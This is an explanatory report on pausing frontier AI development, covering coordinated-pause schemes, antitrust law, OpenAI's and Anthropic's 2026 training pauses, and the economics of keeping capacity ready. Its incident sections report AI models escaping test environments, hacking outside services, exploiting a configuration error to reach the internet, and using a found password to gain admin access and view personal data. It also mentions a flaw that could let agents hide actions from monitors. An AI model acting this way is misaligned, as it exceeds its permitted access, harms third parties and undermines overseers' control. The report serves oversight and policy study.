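1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
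2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer investigates the capability and puts safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research, so that others could not easily copy the dangerous capability. Participants would also have to avoid releasing the weights of frontier models, partly because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

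The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett did not say what score counts as failing, because a threshold set too low would stop harmless work and one set too high would miss dangerous models. They also did not define which other models are "similar", which would determine how many companies had to stop.

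Alaga and Schuett described four ways of running the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, sign contracts with a shared auditor, or follow a legal requirement. In the voluntary version, the developers would make the decisions. With a shared auditor, one organisation could run the tests and notify every participant. A whistleblower programme, or an outside body with the right to inspect documents and interview staff, could help detect cheating.

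Anthropic returned to the idea in June 2026, in an essay on AI systems that build their own successors. In the passage Felstead quotes, a useful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected to join if such verification existed. It also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which is a good test of any proposal. The 2023 scheme has a trigger and a test for lifting the pause, though without numbers, and a choice of adjudicators.

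Altman and Brockman's proposal, which InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026, is less complete. They want common standards so that companies that take more precautions are not put at a competitive disadvantage. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability, and the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. The proposal therefore includes a trigger and a rough idea of how to loosen the restraint, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

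The suggested measure is also hard to use. OpenAI favours perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published because they come from internal code. A joint pause with this trigger would need an auditor who could test every participant's models in the same way.

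### Why competitors can't simply agree to stop

American antitrust law makes the joint versions risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, so companies can't argue that theirs did more good than harm. These include agreements to fix prices and bare agreements to limit output.

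A court could see a pause among AI developers as an agreement to limit output. An agreement to resume together might not help, because it would also set when competing products reach the market. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that the form of the agreement matters a great deal. A promise to slow development collectively looks far worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable, but the second agreement isn't a pause.

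Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that their risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people other than their customers. A court might also be more sympathetic to a monitored pause with a clear trigger. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general even if the federal government approved.

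The antitrust risk varies across the four versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pauses raise little concern, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement. This may help explain why companies have put competitor clauses in their own policies instead of negotiating common ones. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, Felstead argues, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement between the companies.

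A snapback clause could make the agreement's position under antitrust law slightly better or worse. If any participant's defection freed all the others, competition would resume quickly when the agreement failed. But, as with any joint pause, the monitoring rules and the definition of defection would help prove that an agreement existed.

### Guidance, waivers and statutes

The smallest remedy is official guidance. Felstead has suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or the states from suing.

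The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint ventures partial antitrust protection, according to Holland & Knight, which thinks companies may also need government involvement and perhaps a new safe harbour from Congress. In his September essay, Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" so that companies in democratic countries could coordinate. They might agree on tests that a model must pass before further development, or on limits to training compute and the use of AI in AI research. His first step, placing independent evaluators inside each company, needs no agreement between competitors and could make a later pause easier to verify.

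A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the strongest option, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. WPXI reported that in November Amodei called for legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wanted government agencies or licensed third parties to test models, which would mean that companies no longer decide when a threshold has been reached.

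A company worried about falling behind might prefer a waiver to a statute, because the participants could write their own terms for resuming, including immediate release from the agreement if one of them broke it. But neither would bind a developer in China, and Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause require laboratories in more than one country to stop.

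## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of its training without any agreement that rivals would do the same. Neither company stopped all its frontier work. Both companies' safety policies let them take competitors into account, but the conditions they announced for resuming concerned only their own security and models' behaviour.

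| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days, until 1 October |
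| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and some cybersecurity tests | Training in lower-risk environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, until January |

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Many of the tasks involve writing code or using online tools, so a model that breaks out of its practice environment can reach real computers. This is why most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, which comes earlier.

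### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

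The second cause was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI said Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

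OpenAI described its pauses on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it tested and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The post doesn't date this pause but describes it in the past tense, so it was probably over. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

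Many other Astra workloads also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, so for a time its safety researchers could presumably run Astra experiments that their colleagues could not. According to the post, the new security standards took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research, but it gives no staffing figures.

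OpenAI also had to spend more compute on monitoring. It estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If a monitored workload gets no additional machines, then out of every 120 units of compute only 100 do the original work:

100 ÷ 120 ≈ 83%

The work would then run about 17% slower for as long as the monitoring lasted. Research under stricter safeguards may therefore need more hardware to return to its former pace.

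The monitoring system can also cause very short pauses. If it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity, so it stops by default, as with a snapback. Fortune (2026) described this in September as an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI's own wording, its teams pause the activity themselves.

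### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company also paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was much wider than August's.

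The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. It reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place. In its October account, OpenAI attributed the pause to the configuration error.

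During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by attacking them. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, says the company used its strongest models and a large amount of compute for these tests. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. They also escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the passages quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October.

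OpenAI kept its researchers and machines throughout the pause, so it had little to rebuild. Before it could resume, it had to finish its security work, which took 11 days. The resumption date doesn't show when research returned to its former speed. But after so short a pause, it seems very unlikely that the restart was delayed by months, as it was for the United States before its atmospheric nuclear tests of 1962.

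The September incident also raises doubts about how OpenAI decided it was ready to resume in August. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments, yet a configuration error still let a model reach the internet. That model may have had nothing to do with the large run, so the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted the run too early. But when a company sets its own condition for resuming and judges for itself whether it has met that condition, outsiders may learn that the judgement was wrong only after another incident.

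### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's summer pause followed similar failures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside testing partner had left internet access on although the instructions required it to be off. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password while trying to complete an impossible task. It gained administrator access to someone else's system, changed settings and viewed an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape human oversight or coordinated with one another.

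Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. It said on 31 August that this pause had lasted several weeks.

Fortune reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. The moves began before the pause, so they were not meant to occupy staff whose training work had stopped. They probably hurt Anthropic's products more than its frontier research. Over the same period, the company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a tool that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment.

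### The delay to Anthropic's next model

On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in its filing to sell shares to the public that it had delayed pretraining a new base model. According to Tech Trenches, the filing said Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay the work "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that it had delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Tech Trenches treats these as the same delay, which is very likely because the timing and the main reason match.

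Amodei said the delay was also meant to improve the model's alignment, a reason the filing, as reported, had not mentioned. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if by January it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

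Anthropic has already reassigned "dozens" of technical staff to safety work and is moving "over 100 more", according to the essay, which Daily Sabah quotes. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that the second includes some senior technical leaders. The 100 in Mathur's headline therefore excludes the first group. Both groups' new projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The product engineers Anthropic began moving in April were an earlier group.

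Most of the first group came from teams that build and run frontier models, so these moves could affect how quickly Anthropic can restart. If the engineers return in January, the safety projects will lose them just as the new run begins. If they stay, Anthropic will start pretraining with fewer experienced people. Either way, they still work for the company and can advise their old teams, which is better for a quick restart than if they had left for a rival.

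The delay also gives Anthropic time for other work. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is replacing some outside software with its own and improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned. Some of these improvements could also make the delayed model more useful.

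UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledges Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale internal work. He says this work will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Developers use small experiments to choose the data and methods for a large run, so Anthropic may begin in January with a better plan than it had in November.

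The essay also announced a separate hold on the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays". This hold could reduce revenue sooner than the pretraining delay because it withholds models Anthropic has already trained. It did not stop every launch. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the hold covers some newer models until the company's filters against misuse improve.

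thezvi read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, apart from letting independent evaluators into the company. Yet the same filing disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone. A reasonable interpretation is that the company will accept a short unilateral delay to prepare for a particular model, but wants the whole industry to take part in anything longer. The filing warned investors that delays could cost revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

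### The 14-day waiting period

In the same essay, Amodei announced an experiment meant to slow the use of AI in building better AI. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. During the wait, Anthropic can use the model for security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. He also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially.

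This kind of wait targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build the next. Researchers can keep working during the wait, but only with the previous model. How much the wait slows their work depends on how much the new model would have helped.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. In 14 days with the old model, researchers complete as much as they would have done in 11.2 days with the new one:

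14 ÷ 1.25 = 11.2 days, a loss of 2.8 days

After five such models, the lost time totals 14 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a single wait would delay research by seven days. The rule has very little effect while AI contributes little to research, and more as that contribution grows. According to UA.News, Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which slow a chain reaction.

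A waiting period is also easy to reverse, because it ends by itself and Anthropic keeps its staff and hardware at work throughout. But the company's business gives it a strong reason to drop the rule. In thezvi's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", with AI improving AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. The waits would therefore start to hurt Anthropic's business when the company most wanted to move fast.

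Compliance would also be hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research. For example, a project that makes a model better at finding mistakes in code could count as either. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but according to Tech Trenches it does not say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which projects used the new model or publishes such a record.

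### How much time the delays buy

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which estimates how long these measures would delay two AI milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research and development, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

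| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The 14-day figures assume that developers follow the rule throughout "takeoff", the period when AI increasingly automates research and progress accelerates. The 60-to-90-day figures assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so developers could presumably use many small improvements immediately, and the real delay would probably be shorter.

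Lifland's estimate for the six-week pretraining delay is much lower. In his model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He therefore considers the delay less important than the 14-day wait, if developers keep the wait throughout takeoff. The delay happens once and leaves other research running, while the wait applies to each new frontier model and limits how quickly AI can speed up its own development.

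Amodei, by contrast, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close to one another. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the claim, as do many other news reports. Lifland's estimate of two to three days is about 5% to 7% of 42 days, so the work that continues would make up for more than 90% of the delay.

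Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors. If pretraining starts six weeks late, the finished model may well reach customers several weeks late, and a rival could win some of them in that time. Lifland asks when AI will become dangerous. Better post-training, new algorithms and further research can all change that date, and Anthropic has not completely stopped any of them.

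But Amodei and Lifland also seem to disagree about how well other work can replace pretraining. Amodei says smaller-scale research recovers only part of the lost time, while Lifland's result implies that continuing other work recovers nearly all of it in the long run. SemiAnalysis puts pretraining at about 7% of compute, which makes Lifland's result plausible. If progress depended only on compute and the pretraining machines sat idle for six weeks, the loss would be 42 × 0.07 ≈ 3 days. This is a rough check and doesn't reconstruct Lifland's model. It overstates the loss if Anthropic gives the machines other work, and understates it if post-training can't achieve much more without a new base model.

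Both men have reasons to prefer their own account. Amodei wants to show that his company has made a sacrifice. The AI Futures Project advocates limits on compute for AI research and development, which would restrict much of what Anthropic left running. Lifland's estimate is probably the better guide to when dangerous capabilities will arrive, since it at least comes from an explicit model. Amodei's comparison is more useful for predicting whether a developer will agree to pause, because developers worry about losing customers and staff to rivals.

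If Lifland is right, a six-week pause would delay a developer less than the earlier example suggested. In that example, continuing work recovered three of the eight weeks lost to the pause and restart. A developer that recovered nearly all eight would have much less reason to fear a pretraining pause, but the pause would also slow the technology much less.

The delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic wants better protection in place before the new weights exist, because nobody can recover weights once a thief has copied them. Six weeks may be enough to finish a secure cluster. But Lifland thinks reducing the risks of AI to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and six weeks is a very small part of that.

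### Could outsiders tell that anything had stopped?

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter, Archimedes, asked whether anyone could rule out "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway.

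Other commenters doubted this. Jacob Young argued that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone inside the company would expose him if he were using it as cover to race ahead. Afterimage thought a fake pause would throw away Anthropic's reputation for a very small gain, at least until the company was within months of superintelligence. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic had moved researchers to alignment and safety work, which he considered a sacrifice beyond the delay itself.

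Stronger evidence comes from Tech Trenches, a blog generally hostile to Anthropic. It believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a filing for investors carries legal risk. Anthropic also made that disclosure a month before the essay, in a list of business risks, where it could expect little credit for being responsible.

These replies make an invented delay unlikely, but they don't fully answer Archimedes. Anthropic could have planned to start in November, truthfully postponed the start to January, and lost very little because its teams had plenty of post-training to do. In that case, a whistleblower would have no lie to expose. To judge how much the company gave up, an outsider would need to know the original schedule, what the pretraining machines did during the delay, and whether the data and methods for the new run were ready in November.

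According to Tech Trenches, nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. The stated dates are also loose enough to allow a delay of 13 weeks, from 1 November to 31 January, which is more than twice the announced minimum. The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence about the cost of the delay. WPXI reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day because the stock was joining a major set of global indexes.

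OpenAI's pauses left a few more public traces. During its September tests, OpenAI found and reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Brotli project later released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This supports OpenAI's account of what its agents did, but it doesn't show that training stopped.

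Two outside groups had some access to OpenAI's systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

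Independent evaluators inside the companies could do much better. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. An evaluator with similar access could compare training schedules from before and after a pause, or check what a cluster was running.

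Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. To confirm a pretraining delay, an evaluator would need to see a company's plans for its next large run, which the company might be especially reluctant to share.

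### Whether rivals slowed down too

No rival is known to have paused in response to either company. When OpenAI announced its August slowdown, PYMNTS contrasted it with Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence. UA.News compares the two statements in detail and mentions no matching delay by OpenAI. OpenAI had come closest to reciprocating in September, when it matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators. That promise was much easier to match than a pause, because a company can keep it without stopping any work.

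RogerDearnaley suggested that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay had slowed Anthropic. If so, neither company may have gained much on the other, and OpenAI's problems may have made it easier for Anthropic to wait. But OpenAI was responding to its own incidents, and it had resumed frontier reinforcement learning a month before Anthropic's pretraining was originally due to start.

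OpenAI's delay in announcing its restart would have made it hard for even a willing rival to reciprocate. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, 22 days later, a gap twice as long as the pause itself. A competitor that had paused in return and waited for the announcement before resuming would have been idle for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

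## What it costs to keep training teams and compute ready

OpenAI kept its researchers and machines through its 11-day pause in September 2026, as almost any company would have done. A pause of six months or two years would be harder to wait out. A developer could keep paying its training team, assign the team and chips to other work, or lay the team off and hire again later. Economists have studied a similar choice faced by owners of mines, factories and ships.

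### Laying up a tanker

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard model in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), starting from features that most large investments share. Dias and Shackleton list two of these features in *Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates*. The investor cannot recover all the money by reversing the decision, and does not know how much the investment will earn.

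In one of the textbook's examples, the owner of an oil tanker can respond to falling freight rates by sailing at a loss, mothballing the ship with a small crew, or selling it for scrap. A mothballed ship can later return to service. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tanker loses $6,000 a day at sea and would cost $2,000 a day mothballed. Mothballing and later reactivating it would cost another $1 million in total.

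minimum time laid up = $1,000,000 ÷ ($6,000 − $2,000) = 250 days

If the owner expects rates to recover sooner than that, the ship should keep sailing. In the full model, freight rates move unpredictably, so the owner cannot know how long a slump will last and has reason to wait before taking any step that is expensive to undo. Scrapping is the most expensive to undo because the owner would have to buy another ship. Rates must therefore fall further to justify scrapping than to justify laying up, and the required fall is larger when rates fluctuate more.

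For an AI developer, frontier training is like sailing a ship, keeping the team and machines ready is like laying it up, and disbanding them is like scrapping it. Unlike a laid-up ship, however, the developer's chips can earn money from other work during the pause, and its engineers can leave for a rival.

### When staying warm pays

A developer deciding whether to keep its capacity warm can use a simpler rule than the full model. It should stay warm if

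weekly upkeep × weeks of pause < probability of resuming × savings from restarting sooner

Upkeep here means the extra cost compared with disbanding, minus anything the people and machines earn in the meantime. The rule slightly favours disbanding because it assumes that the developer pays upkeep for the whole pause. In practice, the developer could review the decision every month and stop paying if resumption became unlikely.

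In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that halting AI progress and later resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. Keeping training teams and compute ready reduces only the part of the lost ground that comes from a slow restart.

### A gigawatt cluster for half a year

This example assumes a 26-week pause at a developer with a one-gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* takes its figure from the manufacturer Foxconn.

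Data-centre chips often last only about three years, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* Spread over three years, $30 billion of hardware costs $10 billion a year, or $192 million a week. Epoch AI also counts the cost of capital when it annualises such spending, which at an assumed 10% would raise the total to about $12 billion a year.

Electricity costs much less. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, a broker's newsletter, puts the bill for a gigawatt at over half a billion dollars a year, while Digital Citizen puts it at about $1.3 billion, or $25 million a week. If the team has 200 people who cost an average of $2 million a year each, it costs about $8 million a week in total. That pay is a guess, but even at three times as much, the people would cost far less than the machines.

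The developer has already paid most of the hardware cost, so that cost is no reason to disband. The cost of idling the machines is the income they could have earned from inference. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, so it took in $1.82 for each dollar it spent on them. At that rate, a cluster costing $11.3 billion a year for hardware and power would earn about $400 million a week. That rate may be too low, since some of Anthropic's compute was used for training and earned nothing directly. But a developer might have to cut prices to sell an extra gigawatt of compute, so the table assumes $200 million a week.

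It also assumes that idle machines use a fifth of their normal power and that a disbanded team would take ten weeks to restart, as in the earlier example. The other restart times are guesses.

| During the pause | What the cluster does | What the team does | Extra weekly cost compared with disbanding | Cost over 26 weeks | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing | Waits | $188 million | $4.9 billion | 2 weeks |
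| Serving inference | Serves customers | Trains small, permitted models | $8 million | $0.2 billion | 3 weeks |
| Doing safety research | Spends a quarter of its time on safety and the rest on inference | Works on safety | $58 million | $1.5 billion | 4 weeks |
| Disbanded | Serves customers | Leaves | None | None | 10 weeks |

Suppose that each week saved on the restart is worth $100 million. That is less than 8% of weekly revenue at a leading developer such as Anthropic, which took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, based on the $16.8 billion total that thezvi reports. Keeping the team while the cluster serves customers costs $208 million and saves seven weeks, worth $700 million, so it pays if the chance of resuming is above about 30% (208 ÷ 700). For a six-week pause, the threshold is 7%.

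Leaving the cluster idle would lose money on these figures, even if the developer were certain to resume, because it costs $4.9 billion and saves at most $800 million. If the machines have no other use, perhaps because an agreement requires their owner to switch them off, the developer loses no inference income by waiting. The cost of waiting then falls to about $13 million a week for staff pay and standby power, and idling would save money on average if the chance of resuming were above 42%.

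The safety option costs more than the faster restart is worth, so the developer would have to value the research itself at $900 million or more.

These results depend on customers wanting the extra inference, as they did in 2026. In April, an analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) said that AI companies could earn more if they had more compute. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that the price of renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by around 30% since November. If old chips hold their value that well, the three-year lifespan may be too short.

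A developer could give up the cluster as well as the team, but this might not save much, because developers must book much of their capacity years ahead, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Replacing an owned cluster would also take far longer than ten weeks. The fastest project of this size, xAI's Colossus 2, aims to reach a gigawatt in 12 months (Quartz, 2026). Because it is so uncertain how long any pause will last, Dixit and Pindyck's model would support postponing the decision to give up the cluster more strongly than any other step.

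Investors may be harder to keep ready than engineers. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post by wolajacy (2026), argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum and that markets are easily unsettled, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter". The post doesn't estimate how likely this is. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its share sale, according to thezvi, so it could easily pay a training team through a long pause. Paying for hundreds of billions of dollars of future compute would be harder, because those commitments rely on revenue continuing to grow.

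### What comes back quickly

Developers can move chips between jobs quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free scarce compute for other services. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so switching a cluster between the two mostly means loading different software.

The rest of the cluster needs more attention. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and a single bad link can slow or stop them all. An inference service can divide the same machines into small groups and route requests around a fault. Before training resumed after months of inference, engineers would have to retest the connections between groups and replace faulty parts that had not affected customers.

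Data pipelines, the programs that collect, filter and deliver training data, can stop working when someone updates the software around them. Training a small model every week lets a team find such problems during the pause, instead of all at once when it tries to restart.

Some of what the team knows has never been written down. An experienced engineer may recognise an early sign that a run is going wrong, or remember why the team abandoned a promising setting a year ago. Small runs keep much of this knowledge in use, but some problems appear only at full scale.

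Staff who leave are probably the hardest loss to reverse. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that rivals can win over a company's best researchers every week it holds back. Amodei, by contrast, says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because the company was known for a particular responsible or positive practice. A pause for safety might therefore attract some people while driving others away. But the people it attracts may not know how to run a large training job, and Amodei has an obvious interest in saying that responsibility helps recruitment.

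### What aircraft and submarine builders forgot

Nobody seems to have measured how fast an AI team loses its skills, but economists have measured it in manufacturing. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* examines how much labour went into each TriStar, an airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between about 1970 and 1984. The labour needed per aircraft rose again after Lockheed cut production in the later 1970s, though it should have kept falling if the company simply learned by doing.

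Benkard therefore tested a model in which experience builds up with each aircraft and fades with time. His estimates imply that Lockheed lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year. Applied to a complete stop, with no new experience coming in, that rate gives

experience left = 0.61 ^ (length of the pause in years)

A team would lose between 5% and 6% of its experience in a six-week pause, 22% in a 26-week pause, and 63% in a two-year pause. Losing a given share of experience is less serious than losing the same share of output. If doubling a team's experience cuts the labour it needs by 20%, a common textbook figure, losing 22% of its experience would raise the labour it needs by only about 8%.

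AI teams might forget more slowly than Lockheed did, because they keep much of what they know in code and experiment records, or faster, because rivals are so eager to hire their members. Benkard also found that only part of a company's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next, so some of what a pretraining team forgot might have been of little use for the next model.

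British submarine building shows how a longer gap in work can erode skills. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness laid the keel of its last Vanguard-class submarine in 1993 and that of its next nuclear submarine, HMS *Astute*, in 2001. In between, it lost many experienced designers and builders. The new design had serious problems, and Britain had to get help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. *Astute* entered service in 2010, about five years late. *Learning from Experience* (2011), by Schank and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, attributes the delay partly to the gap. The defence ministry had also cut its own technical staff and given the contractor more responsibility for the design, so the skills lost during the gap do not explain the whole delay.

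The yard had kept its site and some of its workforce but had no comparable design work to keep its submarine designers in practice. A developer that ran its cluster for customers but stopped all model development would be in a similar position.

### Capping research while leaving inference free

Several proposals would make the switch from research to inference compulsory. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and talent to inference, new applications or safer research.

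The AI Futures Project suggests requiring a company to use at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for improving its models. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) would accept a stricter stopgap that cuts compute for AI research to zero or to 10% of spending at the end of 2026. He would prefer companies to slow down now rather than promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous, partly because making a sacrifice today shows others that they are serious.

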